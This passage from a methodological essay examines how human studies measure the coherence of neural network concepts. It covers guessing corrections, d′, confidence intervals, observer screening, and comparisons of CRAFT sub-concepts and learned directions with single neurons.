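This gives (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.625 for the intruder score and (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70 for the two-choice score, so the group in the two-choice task still looks slightly more coherent.

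The formula assumes that on each question people either know the answer or guess blindly. *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023), a guide to the statistics of taste tests, says it is almost always unreasonable to assume the strict version of this, in which some people always know and the rest always guess. Observers often have a vague impression that one image fits better, so they are right more often than guessers but less often than people who know.

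### Sensitivity

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychophysics, models such vague impressions directly. Suppose that each query image gives the observer a feeling of how well it fits the group, and that this feeling varies randomly around an average. The sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages for members and non-members, measured in standard deviations of the random variation. An observer who sees one of each picks the image with the stronger feeling. The difference between the two feelings has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the accuracy is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for d′ gives

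d′ = √2 · z(*p*),

where z is the inverse of Φ.

Colin and colleagues (2024) report accuracies of 76.2% for neurons and 85.1% for learned directions when both panels show similar kinds of object. Since z(0.762) = 0.713 and z(0.851) = 1.041, the sensitivities (d′ = √2 z) are 1.01 and 1.47. The same gain of 8.9 points would raise d′ much more near the top of the scale, because the last few errors are the hardest to remove. Going from 90% to 98.9% raises d′ from 1.81 to 3.24.

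A perfect score has no finite d′. In the study by Laina and colleagues, for example, people made no errors in 600 answers about one set of MoCo's groups. The lower end of the confidence interval, 99.4%, converts to a d′ of 3.55, so one can say only that d′ is probably above that. Converting an average score to d′ can also mislead. If half the units score 95% and half score 57.4%, the mean score of 76.2% converts to a d′ of 1.01, but the mean of the units' own d′ values, 2.33 and 0.26, is 1.30. It is safer to estimate d′ for each unit and then average, provided each unit has enough answers.

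### The same sensitivity in different tasks

Researchers who study taste and smell have developed models of how often people should answer correctly at a given d′ in many tasks. These models are called Thurstonian, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In the triangle test, the simplest intruder task, people taste three samples, two of them identical, and pick the odd one. In the model, they pair the two samples that seem most alike and choose the third. They can make mistakes because the two identical samples happen to taste different, or because the odd one tastes like one of the others.

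*Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (Bi and Kuesten, 2025) recommends d′ as a common scale because in theory it doesn't depend on the task. Its supplementary materials include worked examples in which d′ is close to 1 in every task. The last column here adds the correction for guessing.

| Task | Chance level | Accuracy at d′ ≈ 1 | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples, choose the sweeter | 50% | 76% | 52% |
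| Three samples, choose the sweetest | 33% | 64% | 46% |
| One reference and two samples, choose the match | 50% | 58% | 16% |
| Triangle test | 33% | 42% | 13% |

The corrected scores range from 13% to 52%, although the difference between the samples is the same in all four rows. People do much better when they know what to look for. The triangle formula converts the 2024 scores above from 76.2% and 85.1% to about 42% and 50%.

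An intruder task also needs many answers to detect a weak difference. Christensen calculates that a triangle test needs 297 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a d′ of 0.9. His approximate formula gives only about 25 answers for a task in which observers choose which of two samples has more of a named quality.

In the opening comparison, the two-choice formula gives a d′ of 1.47 for the score of 85%. At that sensitivity, an observer who knew what to look for would find the odd image among five 64% of the time. Scoring 70% would require a d′ of about 1.66, or more if the observer had to work out what the odd image lacks. By this measure, the group in the intruder task is more coherent, which is the opposite of what the correction for guessing suggested.

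However, the two-choice formula also assumes that people know what to look for, whereas in the image experiments they have to learn it from the reference images. With a single reference, the task would match the table's third row, and 85% would correspond to a d′ of 2.75. People can learn more from ten references than from one, so the right value is probably between 1.47 and 2.75, and the order of the two groups is uncertain.

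Craven (1992), in *A table of d′ for M-alternative odd-man-out forced-choice procedures*, simulated intruder tasks with 3 to 32 items. Experimenters can look up d′ for five images in the table, but they have to trust its model of how people choose. Versfeld, Dai and Green, in *The optimum decision rules for the oddity task*, show that the best strategy depends on how strongly the observations are correlated, and that the commonly used rule is the special case of high correlation. These models also assume that items differ in only one way, while photographs differ in many. Conversion to d′ is therefore most useful for comparing scores within one kind of task. To compare two methods of forming groups, it is better to run the same task on both.

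### How certain is a score?

The simplest margin of error assumes that answers are independent and equally likely to be correct. If a proportion *p* of *n* answers are correct, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For SeLa's groups of lowest purity, 71.8% of 600 answers were correct, which gives a margin of 3.6 percentage points. This method is unreliable near 100%. For 599 correct answers out of 600, it gives an interval that ends above 100%, and for 600 out of 600, an interval of zero width. Laina and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities and gives 99.1% to 100% for 599 correct answers and 99.4% to 100% for 600.

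Neither method accounts for dependence between answers. The 600 answers cover only ten groups, with three people answering each question. If a group consists of grainy photos with nothing in common, all 60 answers about it will tend to be poor. Those answers provide much more information about that group than about SeLa's other groups.

Agreement between people shows that part of this dependence is real. Laina and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha,

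α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is how often two answers to the same question differ, and *D*ₑ is how often two answers would differ if one drew them at random from all the answers. Suppose three people answer four questions by choosing the left or right image, and their choices are LLL, RRR, LLR and RRL. Of the twelve pairs of answers to the same question, four differ, so *D*ₒ = 0.333. There are six Ls and six Rs in total, so two randomly drawn answers differ with probability 6/11, or 0.545. Alpha is then 1 − 0.333/0.545 = 0.39. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

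If every question in a two-choice task is equally hard and people answer independently, alpha should be about (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is accuracy. At 71.8% accuracy that is 0.19, but the reported alpha was 0.33, so people tended to succeed or fail on the same questions. The excess corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17 between the correctness of two answers to one question. That correlation alone makes the 600 answers equivalent to about 450 independent ones and widens the margin of error from 3.6 to 4.2 points. Differences between whole groups of images could widen it much further, but the amount can't be calculated from the published averages.

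Alpha should not replace accuracy, because three people who all choose the same wrong image agree perfectly. Alpha can also be low when people seem to agree. If two observers independently call 95% of groups meaningful, they will give the same answer about 90% of the time, but alpha will be around zero because they don't agree on which groups make up the other 5%.

### What happens to the p-value

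A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Ignoring the dependence between answers can make the p-value far too small. Suppose an experimenter tests ten groups from each of two methods, with 60 answers per group. People get 480 of 600 answers right for method A (80%) and 450 of 600 for method B (75%). If the experimenter treats all answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points. The 5-point difference is then 2.07 standard errors, and the p-value is 0.04, which most journals would accept as evidence that A is better.

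Suppose that the ten group scores within each method have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the experimenter treats each group as a single observation, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 4.5 points, and the p-value rises to about 0.28. Both calculations use the same answers, but the first tests whether people would do better on A's ten groups than on B's ten if they answered more questions about those same groups, while the second tests whether A's groups are better in general.

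The same reasoning applies to people. Someone who is tired or has misunderstood the instructions will do badly on many questions. This matters little in the study by Laina and colleagues, in which 25,829 participants gave roughly 36,000 answers. It matters more when each person answers 40 questions, as in the studies of single neurons.

Averaging scores over people ignores how those people differ, and the same is true of averaging over image groups. In 2024, Colin and colleagues compared participants' average scores, so their test shows that other people would probably give the same result for the same 80 units. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the units. Their margin of about 2 points for 84 units of ResNet-50 implies that unit scores have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the spread is similar, the gap between 76.2% and 85.1% would be about six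 standard errors, so that result should hold for other units too.

A mixed-effects logistic regression handles both kinds of dependence at once. It models the probability *p* that a given person answers correctly about a given group as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · method + *u*(person) + *v*(group).

Here "method" is 0 or 1, and *b* is the difference between the two methods that the experimenter wants to estimate. Each person has an adjustment *u*, and each group has an adjustment *v*. The model treats these as random draws from two normal distributions and estimates how wide the distributions are. For example, if *a* corresponds to 80% and *v* has a standard deviation of 0.6, a group one standard deviation below average will score 69%, and a group one standard deviation above average will score 88%. The uncertainty in *b* then reflects the limited number of people and groups as well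 as the number of answers.

In a forced-choice task, *p* should not fall below chance (*c*), so it is better to apply the formula to the corrected score (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Linander has proposed similar models for taste tests, with random effects for individual tasters and results on the d′ scale. Linander also warns that simpler analyses often ignore variables that affect the outcome.

### Many groups or many answers per group?

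An experimenter who can afford 600 answers could collect 60 about each of ten groups or a single answer about each of 600. If *G* is the number of groups and *r* the number of answers per group, the standard error of the average is roughly

√(*s*²/*G* + *w*²/(*Gr*)),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies and *w* is that of single answers about one group. More answers about the same groups reduce only the second term. For an average accuracy of 80% and *s* = 10 points, the results are as follows.

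| Groups | Answers per group | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 30 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 600 | 1 | 1.6 |

Most of the benefit comes from going from ten groups to sixty, and beyond 200 there is little left to gain.

Colin and colleagues tested this choice in a pilot for their 2026 study. They collected answers about 80 neurons of DINOv2, whose average score was 0.5555, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from the data to see how much the average varied. Its standard deviation was 0.029 with ten fully tested neurons, 0.014 with 30 and 0.006 with 60. With all 80 neurons but only three answers about one image for each, it was 0.028. They concluded that testing more neurons was the better use of money.

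The conclusion is probably right, but these numbers don't establish it. Any 60 of the 80 neurons will have an average close to that of all 80, because they are mostly the same neurons. The reported figures match those expected from drawing without replacement when the neurons' scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the 60 neurons were used to estimate the average for *all* the neurons in the network, the standard error would be about 0.013, twice the reported value. The designs also require different numbers of answers, since three for each of 80 neurons is 240 in total, while full data for 30 neurons took at least 300. Colin and colleagues also make a better argument, that the 80 neurons are a sample from a much larger population and that only testing more neurons makes the sample more representative.

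However, three answers are far too few to judge an individual group. Even 30 answers at 80% accuracy leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Researchers need many answers about each group to find the polysemantic units or to check whether a few groups are much worse than the average.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose their sample sizes to get a fair average for each network and a usable score for each unit. They first ran a pilot on themselves and other lab members, who each saw units from GoogLeNet and from the ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading changes. The two networks differed by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15. From this they calculated that they needed 86 units per network for a 95% chance of detecting such a difference at a strict significance level of 0.01. They also wanted the standard deviation of each unit's measured accuracy to be no more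 than about 10 points, so they chose 30 answers per unit. At 40 questions per person, 86 units would have required 64.5 people, so they settled on 84 units and 63 people.

This calculation applies only to a difference of 10 points. The number of units needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 5-point difference would take about 340 units per network. Lab members are also likely to be more careful than online workers, whose errors make real differences harder to detect. Colin and colleagues based their 2024 sample of at least 60 people per condition on the same calculation, though it was originally used to find the number of units, and the number of people followed from that.

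### Screening the observers

Online experiments need a way to remove people who don't pay attention. The studies in the table exclude people who do badly in the practice trials or in catch trials, which are obvious questions mixed in with the real ones.

| Study | Main requirements | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | At most three attempts at the practice trials, 4 of 5 catch trials right, 135 to 2,500 seconds in total | 43% of answers |
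| Colin and colleagues, 2024 | 5 of 9 practice trials and 4 of 5 catch trials right, no extreme completion time | 19% of people |
| Colin and colleagues, 2026 | 4 of 6 practice trials and all 4 catch trials right, no extreme completion time | about 14% of people |

Zimmermann and colleagues had the highest exclusion rate, 43%, although they also had the strictest entry requirements. They accepted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%. The 43% includes answers from repeat participants.

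This kind of screening lets some random clickers through. In the 2024 study, a random clicker had a 50% chance of passing the practice trials and a 19% chance of passing the catch trials, so about 9% would pass both. Random clicking pulls every two-choice score towards 50%. If a tenth of the answers are random, a true accuracy of 85% appears as 81.5%, and a true difference of 10 points appears as 9. Random clicking therefore makes real differences look smaller, but it creates a false one only if one condition has more random clickers than the other.

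Strict screening can instead make the score too high to represent people in general. Catch trials mainly test attention, but practice trials can also test ability, so removing everyone who fails the practice trials leaves people who are good at the task. If the practice trials are also harder in one condition, screening removes more of the weaker observers there and makes the comparison unfair. The simplest safeguard is to report the results with and without the exclusions. Zimmermann and colleagues published the rejected answers along with the accepted ones, so others can do this for their study.

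Both groups of researchers aimed to pay about $15 or $16 an hour. Payment gives people a reason to finish quickly, because a worker who clicks through at random earns more per hour if nobody notices. Volunteers have less reason to cheat, but they are often colleagues or students who know what the researcher hopes to find. A pilot on lab members can show whether a task is possible at all, but it is a poor way to estimate how well the public will do.

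Workers can now also pass a question to an AI system, and the usual checks offer little protection because a system that can describe nine photos will also get an obvious catch trial right. The problem is worst for written descriptions. If three workers paste in text from the same chatbot, their descriptions will be similar and agreement on the unit will seem high, even if none of them looked at the images. Experimenters can record pasting and typing times, or ask each person to click on the pattern they described, which takes more effort to delegate.

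### Whose coherence?

Laina and colleagues define coherence using an observer picked at random from a pool, so the score depends on who is in the pool. This may not matter much for everyday photos. Borowski and colleagues found that laypeople did about as well as people who knew neural networks, and Fel and colleagues also tested both groups for CRAFT. But these groups differed in how well they knew neural networks, which is different from knowing what the images show.

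Knowledge of the subject matters when the images show X-rays, skin lesions or pressed plants. A radiologist may see at once that ten chest X-rays show fluid around the lungs, while a layperson doesn't know which differences between the images to ignore. A low score from laypeople would then reflect their lack of training. A high score can also mislead, if they notice the same hospital's marker in the corner of all ten images and never look at the lungs. Testing both experts and laypeople could separate these cases. A group that only experts can learn probably depends on medical knowledge, while a group that laypeople learn equally well may depend on something more superficial, which the experimenter should identify.

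Experts are scarce, but asking each one more questions doesn't make up for having few. If experts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of five experts has a standard error of 3.6 points even after thousands of answers, and the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. For a specialised collection, ten experts who answer 40 questions each will usually give better evidence than two who answer 200 each.

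## Whether sub-concepts are more coherent than the concepts they come from

An incoherent group may mix several patterns that people would easily recognise separately. CRAFT, the factorization method of Fel and colleagues, can therefore split a concept into sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested with 73 people whether the sub-concepts are more coherent than the original concept.

### How concepts merge, and how CRAFT separates them

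The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. To tell parachutes from everything else, the network must give all pictures of parachutes a high score on the same sum, but it doesn't have to keep canopies apart from people in harnesses. Researchers therefore often assume that the activations of one class grow more alike from layer to layer, and that patterns that were separate in early layers blend in later ones. Fel and colleagues build on this assumption and illustrate their method with the ImageNet class "parachute".

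An invented version of that class illustrates the problem. One neuron in an earlier layer responds to canopies, another responds to harnesses, and a neuron in a late layer adds their activations.

| Crop | Earlier layer, neuron 1 | Earlier layer, neuron 2 | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Person in a harness | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Canopy and harness | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three crops have the same activation in the late layer, so no factorization there can separate them, however many directions it uses. In the earlier layer, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) separate them. Real activations are unlikely to be identical, but the more similar they are in a late layer, the harder it is to separate the crops there.

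CRAFT splits a concept in three steps:

1. Rank the crops by their coefficient for the concept and keep the top 10%.
2. Record the activations of these crops in an earlier layer.
3. Factorize the new activations. Each resulting direction is a sub-concept, and its top crops form the sub-concept's group.

Fel and colleagues recommend splitting concepts that people find hard to understand into sub-concepts. They also point out that the ordinary procedure already does this once, since it splits up the images of a single class at a layer before the output.

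The procedure moves to an earlier layer and also uses a tenth of the crops, all of which activate the parent concept strongly. If the resulting groups are more coherent, either change could be the reason.

### A gain of five points in the intruder task

Fel and colleagues recruited 36 machine learning experts through an announcement at their own laboratory and company. The other 37 participants were lay people. No participants were paid. Each participant looked for the intruder in 30 sets of five crops, 15 from concepts and 15 from sub-concepts, then answered 15 questions of another kind. The session took about four to six minutes, or five to eight seconds per question.

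The intruder always came from another concept in the same class, and random guessing would identify it 20% of the time. The published results are percentages, each of which corresponds to a whole number of answers.

| | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, concepts | 70.19% (379 of 540) | 61.08% (339 of 555) |
| Intruder found, sub-concepts | 74.81% (404 of 540) | 67.03% (372 of 555) |
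| Gain, in points | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| p-value of the gain | 0.18 | 0.043 |

Fel and colleagues report that the gain was significant for lay people but not for experts. They conclude that splitting can make concepts slightly easier to understand.

The study made two comparisons, and either could have passed the 5% threshold by luck. The simplest correction for this doubles the p-value for lay people to 0.086, so neither gain is then significant on its own.

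The results also don't show that splitting helps lay people more than experts. The two gains differ by only 1.3 points. The p-values imply standard errors of about 3.5 points for the experts' gain and 2.9 for the lay people's, so the difference between the gains has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Splitting also removed similar shares of each group's errors, 15.5% for experts and 15.3% for lay people.

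Combining the two audiences is more informative about whether splitting concepts helps at all. The average gain, weighted by precision, is 5.4 points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 and a p-value of about 0.016. This suggests a small gain for both audiences. The correction for two comparisons matters if the question is whether lay people in particular benefit.

This still treats the tested concepts as the only ones of interest. Suppose everyone saw the same 15 sets of each kind, and the difficulty of the sets has a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of 5.5 points, as large as the gain. Comparing each sub-concept with its own parent could reduce that uncertainty if parents and their sub-concepts tend to be hard or easy together.

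The average also doesn't show where the gain comes from. Cleanly splitting a group with two unrelated themes would raise its idealised score from 75% to 100%. An average gain of about five points could therefore mean that the method separated two such themes in one concept in five while the others stayed as they were, or that every group became slightly tighter. The first would be a success for the method, but the second could happen with almost any way of making groups smaller.

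Experts also scored 9 points higher than lay people on the undivided concepts, which is more than either group improved when the concepts were split. The experts may have been more used to looking at such crops, or may have tried harder because colleagues had asked them to take part.

### Choosing between a group and a part of it

For the remaining 15 questions, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose the group that suited it better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76.1% of the time (411 of 540 answers) and lay people 74.95% of the time (416 of 555). Fel and colleagues report odds ratios of 3.53 for experts and 2.99 for lay people, with p-values below 0.001 for both.

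Because no other condition is involved, the odds ratio should be the number of choices for the sub-concept divided by the number for the parent. For lay people this gives 416/139 = 2.99, as reported. For experts it gives 411/129 = 3.19, but the reported figure is 3.53, which would correspond to choosing the sub-concept 77.9% of the time. No whole number of answers out of 540 gives exactly 3.53. A regression that estimates the odds for a typical person and allows for differences between people can produce a higher figure than the pooled answers. But it would probably raise the figure for lay people too, unless they differed much less from one another. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion that people preferred the sub-concept.

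A bigger problem is that these questions have no correct answer, because the crop belongs to both groups. Unlike the intruder task, this one measures a preference, which may have little to do with whether the parent was hard to understand. Suppose the parent contains only red canopies and the sub-concept contains only red canopies seen from below. Both are coherent, but someone who sees another red canopy from below will still say that the sub-concept suits it better.

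A smaller group can even appear more coherent than its parent just because of how its crops were chosen. Suppose a parent has six other crops, whose similarities to the query image are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three most similar crops average 0.77, compared with 0.55 for all six. The three most similar crops would have the higher average for any query image and any parent, unless all the parent's crops were equally similar to the query. Three crops drawn at random would average 0.55 in the long run, so small size alone gives no advantage. But a smaller group whose crops are more alike will appear more coherent, whether or not they share anything that the network treats as a concept.

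### Controls of the same size

To find out whether CRAFT's sub-concepts are more coherent than other narrow groups, an experimenter would have to compare them with groups of the same size made in other ways.

| Control group | What it would mean if people did as well with it as with CRAFT's sub-concept |
|---|---|
| Random crops from the parent | The content of the sub-concept doesn't matter |
| The nearest neighbours of one crop from the parent | Any set of similar crops is enough |
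| A new factorization of the same crops in the same late layer | Moving to an earlier layer doesn't help |
| Sub-concepts from a network with random weights | People are responding to something that requires no learning, such as colour |

For the nearest neighbours, the experimenter should choose a crop at random, collect the crops closest to it, and withhold one of these at random as the query. Starting from the query itself would give its neighbours the unfair advantage described above.

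The control with random weights may be harder to beat than it sounds. When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on such a network to check that its results depend on training, the concepts mostly grouped crops by colour. These groups don't reflect anything the network has learned, but people can easily spot a brown crop among blue ones. Earlier layers also tend to respond to simpler patterns than later ones, so a split that relies on them might partly sort crops by colour or texture.

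The intruder task needs the same controls, with intruders drawn from a common pool. Any narrower group is likely to score somewhat higher, because its crops are more alike while the intruder is no more similar to them. A gain of five points may be smaller than groups of nearest neighbours would show.

Replacing the preference question with one that has a correct answer would also help. An experimenter could show reference images from one sub-concept and from another part of the same parent, then ask which group a new crop belongs to. If people can sort new canopies from new harnesses, they can see the boundary between the two, but a score of 50%, which is chance, would mean the split looks arbitrary to them.

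### Coherence against breadth

Repeated splitting can make almost any group coherent. If CRAFT starts with 10,000 crops, its 10% rule leaves 1,000 for the first split, 100 for the second and 10 for the third. The last ten might all show the same red canopy against the same sky. Observers would find every intruder, but their success would show only that those ten of the 10,000 crops are coherent.

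Splitting concepts also increases the number of groups. Fel and colleagues used 25 directions in their experiments. Splitting each of a class's 25 concepts into three parts, and each part into three again, would give a person 225 groups to look at to understand that one class. With enough splitting, looking at the groups would take longer than looking at the photos.

Breadth is also useful in itself. A network may have a direction that responds to all kinds of animals and use it to rule out every class of vehicle. Splitting its group by species would raise the intruder score, but a group of spaniels would not show that the direction also responds to lizards. A method that aims only for the highest coherence will tend to discard such directions.

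Experimenters should therefore report how much a group covers along with its coherence. One measure of coverage is the share of the parent's crops that at least one sub-concept accounts for. Two methods are then comparable if they cover the same share with the same number of groups. If one method reaches 80% accuracy with five groups and another reaches 85% with fifty, the extra five points may only reflect the smaller size of the groups.

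Testing whether people can tell siblings (parts of the same parent concept) apart also suggests when to stop splitting. A split is worth keeping if people had trouble with the parent and can tell its parts apart. If the parent was already clear, the split adds detail that may or may not be useful. If people can't tell the parts apart, the split only adds more concepts to the list.

### Later tests of concept hierarchies

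More recent methods try to learn broad and narrow concepts together. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its directions in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the activations several times, using only the first few directions, then a larger number, and finally all of them. The training loss adds up the errors:

Σᵢ ‖**x** − **x̂**(first *m*ᵢ directions)‖², with *m*₁ < *m*₂ < …

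The earliest directions have to do a reasonable job alone, which favours broad patterns, and the later ones can add detail.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They used the answers to validate an automatic score based on the similarity of a unit's images, and the majority choice agreed with the score in 79% of cases. The best units of Matryoshka autoencoders usually scored higher than the best units of ordinary autoencoders of the same size. But this comparison relies on the automatic score, and the question put to people favours narrow units, such as one for close-ups of koalas that was among the highest scoring.

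Pach and colleagues' results also show that adding directions doesn't always make groups more coherent. As they widened a Matryoshka autoencoder, the scores rose overall until it had four times as many directions as the network layer had dimensions, then fell. At the largest sizes, the scores were lower than with no widening. The added directions don't necessarily divide the concepts that the autoencoder already represents.

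In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing parent and child concepts. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 8,192 directions on small patches of images. They call one concept the parent of another if it is nearly always active in the patches where the other is active. Online workers rated 908 concepts for consistency from 1 to 5, based on five top images with the active regions highlighted. They rated more than half as mostly or completely consistent.

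Concepts that were active in fewer images got slightly higher ratings. Wittenmayer and colleagues expected this, since a general concept covers more varied images. The result fits the idea that narrow concepts are more coherent, but the comparison is between rare and common concepts across the whole network. Comparing each sub-concept's ratings with those of the concept it came from would be a more direct test.

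The study included 92 groups of randomly chosen images as a control. The researchers excluded anyone who rated any of these groups above 3. This removes careless and overly generous raters, but it also means the random groups can't serve as an independent baseline, because none of their remaining ratings can be above 3.

In another task, workers judged 990 pairs of parent and child concepts and rated most of them mostly or fully related. This is a weak requirement, since a canopy and a harness are related without either being a kind of the other. To check which concept was the parent, Wittenmayer and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.5 instead of people. Out of 1,000 pairs, it classified both concepts as consistent in 727 and identified a clear direction in 376. Its answer matched their method's in 300 pairs, which is 80% of the clear cases but only 30% of all pairs.

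In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of autoencoder without human observers. They used the similarity score of Pach and colleagues to measure how specific a concept is, so a child concept should score higher than its parent because it is narrower. The same score can therefore count as evidence of a clearer concept in one study and a narrower one in another. The CRAFT experiments leave open whether sub-concepts are clearer or only narrower.

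One of the six types has a built-in hierarchy of 361 parent concepts with 16 children each. The children were mostly less specific than their parents, and some had no clear meaning. Forcing a method to split every concept into the same number of parts can evidently make the parts worse.

A Matryoshka autoencoder trained on CLIP had a parent concept that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, apparently because CLIP learned from captions and all three go with the word "pool". Observers would probably find the sub-concepts much more coherent than the parent. But the parent correctly reflects a connection that CLIP had made, which the sub-concepts alone wouldn't show.

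Grandien and colleagues also describe absorption, a problem that could distort a human test. It occurs when some images that belong in the parent's group activate only the child. For example, a "tennis" direction might stay inactive when the "tennis racket" direction is active, so the parent's group would lack the images with rackets. The parent would then look less coherent than the concept it stands for, and splitting would seem to improve coherence more than it does. An experimenter could avoid this by adding the children's images to the parent's group before testing it.

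*SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, combining narrow "child" concepts into broader "parent" concepts, such as "truck" and "jeep" into "vehicle". Its automatic score is the average similarity between the children of one parent, with a maximum of 1. For ImageNet photos in one of the models, the median parent scored 0.9999. The children may be distinct but very similar concepts, or the method may have found the same concept several times. Asking people to sort new images between children of the same parent would distinguish these explanations.

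## Whether learned directions are more coherent than single neurons

Replacing a neuron with a learned direction is like splitting a concept, because the direction should keep one of the neuron's themes and drop the others. Colin and colleagues compared neurons with learned directions in experiments with hundreds of observers. They published the study as *Local vs distributed representations* in 2024 and retitled it *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* when they revised it in March 2026.

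### Three experiments on two networks

The revised study collected 16,835 responses from 481 people about two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. It tested 80 neurons from each network, and those in ResNet-50 came from 43 layers. Participants saw two panels of nine photos and chose between two queries, as in the experiments of Borowski and colleagues. Each person did 40 trials, either all about neurons or all about directions. The 2024 version reported 15,720 responses from 560 participants, all about ResNet-50, and its third experiment combined photos with synthetic images.

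Colin and colleagues gave every neuron a partner direction in four steps:

1. Rank ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos by the neuron's activation and keep the top 300.
2. Factorize the layer's activations for these 300 photos into ten directions with CRAFT.
3. Find the strongest direction in each photo, and keep the direction that is strongest in the most photos.
4. Rank photos by their activation along that direction to obtain its group.

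People did better with the directions in all three experiments. The last column gives the share of the errors on neurons that disappeared.

| Experiment | Neurons | Directions | Gain, in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary panels | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, panels matched for kind of object | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 | 37% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 | 19% |

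Besides comparing participants' averages, the 2024 version used a mixed-effects logistic regression that let the advantage of directions vary from unit to unit. The result held, with directions significantly ahead of single neurons in all three experiments. The larger gain with matched panels is less certain, because a joint analysis of both ResNet-50 experiments found no significant difference between the two gains.

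The advantage of learned directions over single neurons grew with depth. With matched panels, participants' accuracy on neurons fell sharply in the last of ResNet-50's four blocks of layers, where neurons respond most to particular classes. This fits the idea that a single neuron is more likely to mix several patterns in later layers.

The revised paper weakens Colin and colleagues' 2024 claim that the network relies more on directions than on neurons. In the 2024 version, they set each unit's activation to zero and measured how far the network's score for the class fell. It fell further for directions than for neurons in every part of the network but one. The revised version instead estimates importance from the rate at which the score changes. By this measure, directions and neurons are equally important in ResNet-50, and directions are only slightly more important in VGG16. The directions,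 with which people performed better, are therefore at least as important to these networks as the neurons.

The choice of unit also affects which network looks more understandable. VGG16's neurons scored between ResNet-50's two results, so the networks look about equal on neurons, but VGG16's directions scored below both of ResNet-50's results. Compared using the matched panels, VGG16 goes from 0.9 points ahead on neurons to 3.6 points behind on directions. The 0.9-point lead is well within the margin of error, so it's safer to say that a small difference appears than that the order reverses. This could happen if ResNet-50's patterns line up with its neurons less well than VGG16's do. The nine networks of Zimmermann and colleagues, which all scored about 80% on neurons, might then differ more on directions.

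### The commonest of ten directions

People usually fit a decomposition to a whole layer, or at least to all the images of a class. These experiments fit each decomposition only to a single neuron's 300 top-ranked photos. They therefore show that one can usually find a direction more coherent than the neuron among its top photos. They don't show that an autoencoder trained on the whole layer would find that direction, or that most of the autoencoder's directions would be as coherent.

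Colin and colleagues showed participants only the most common of the ten directions, and they defend this choice in an appendix. They expect a neuron to mix fewer than ten patterns, so some directions will contain only leftover noise, and a random choice would sometimes pick one of these. Choosing the direction that matters most to the network's output would favour directions over neurons, because the researchers hadn't chosen the neurons by importance. They consider frequency a criterion that favours neither directions nor neurons.

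The comparison isn't quite symmetric, because the neuron is shown with all its themes while the direction is the best represented of ten. Suppose that a neuron's top photos show fish scales in 150 cases, wire fences in 100 and various other things in 50. The most common direction will probably stand for scales. Participants in the direction condition then see mostly scales, while those in the neuron condition see scales and fences together, so the direction group should do better. Nobody has tested whether the fences are also represented by a direction that people can recognise.

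Suppose, for illustration, that the most common direction accounts for 30% of the photos and scores 85%, while the other nine account for the rest and average 70%. The ten directions together would then score 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 70 = 74.5%, slightly less than the 76.2% for neurons in the matched experiment. The other nine could actually score much higher, and finding out would require testing all ten and weighting each score by the number of photos that direction accounts for.

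The photo collection may also have favoured the most common direction. Colin and colleagues drew a neuron's nine reference images at random from its top 150, but the validation set has only 50 photos of each class. Even a neuron that detected zebras perfectly would therefore have, on average, at most three zebras among its reference images, and the rest would show whatever ranked next. A direction that is strongest in many of 300 photos, which must come from at least six classes, is more likely to represent something widespread, such as stripes, that can fill a whole panel. If neurons in the last layers are often specific to one class, this alone could explain some of the growth with depth. A larger collection, such as ImageNet's training set, would remove the problem.

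Participants can answer correctly by ruling out the wrong query, and this alone gave 60.0% accuracy on ResNet-50's neurons. Measuring this for the directions would show whether their gain of 4 to 9 points comes from people recognising the pattern or from an easier contrast between the panels.

### Smaller studies without a neuron condition

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, by O'Mahony and colleagues, also starts from a neuron's top photos but keeps every theme it finds. The method takes the 100 photos that most activate a neuron in a late layer of Inception-V3 and repeatedly merges the photos or clusters whose activations are closest, until the clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold. It then discards outliers and any cluster with fewer than five photos. For each remaining cluster, it averages the photos' activation lists and scales the result to length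 1 to get a concept vector.

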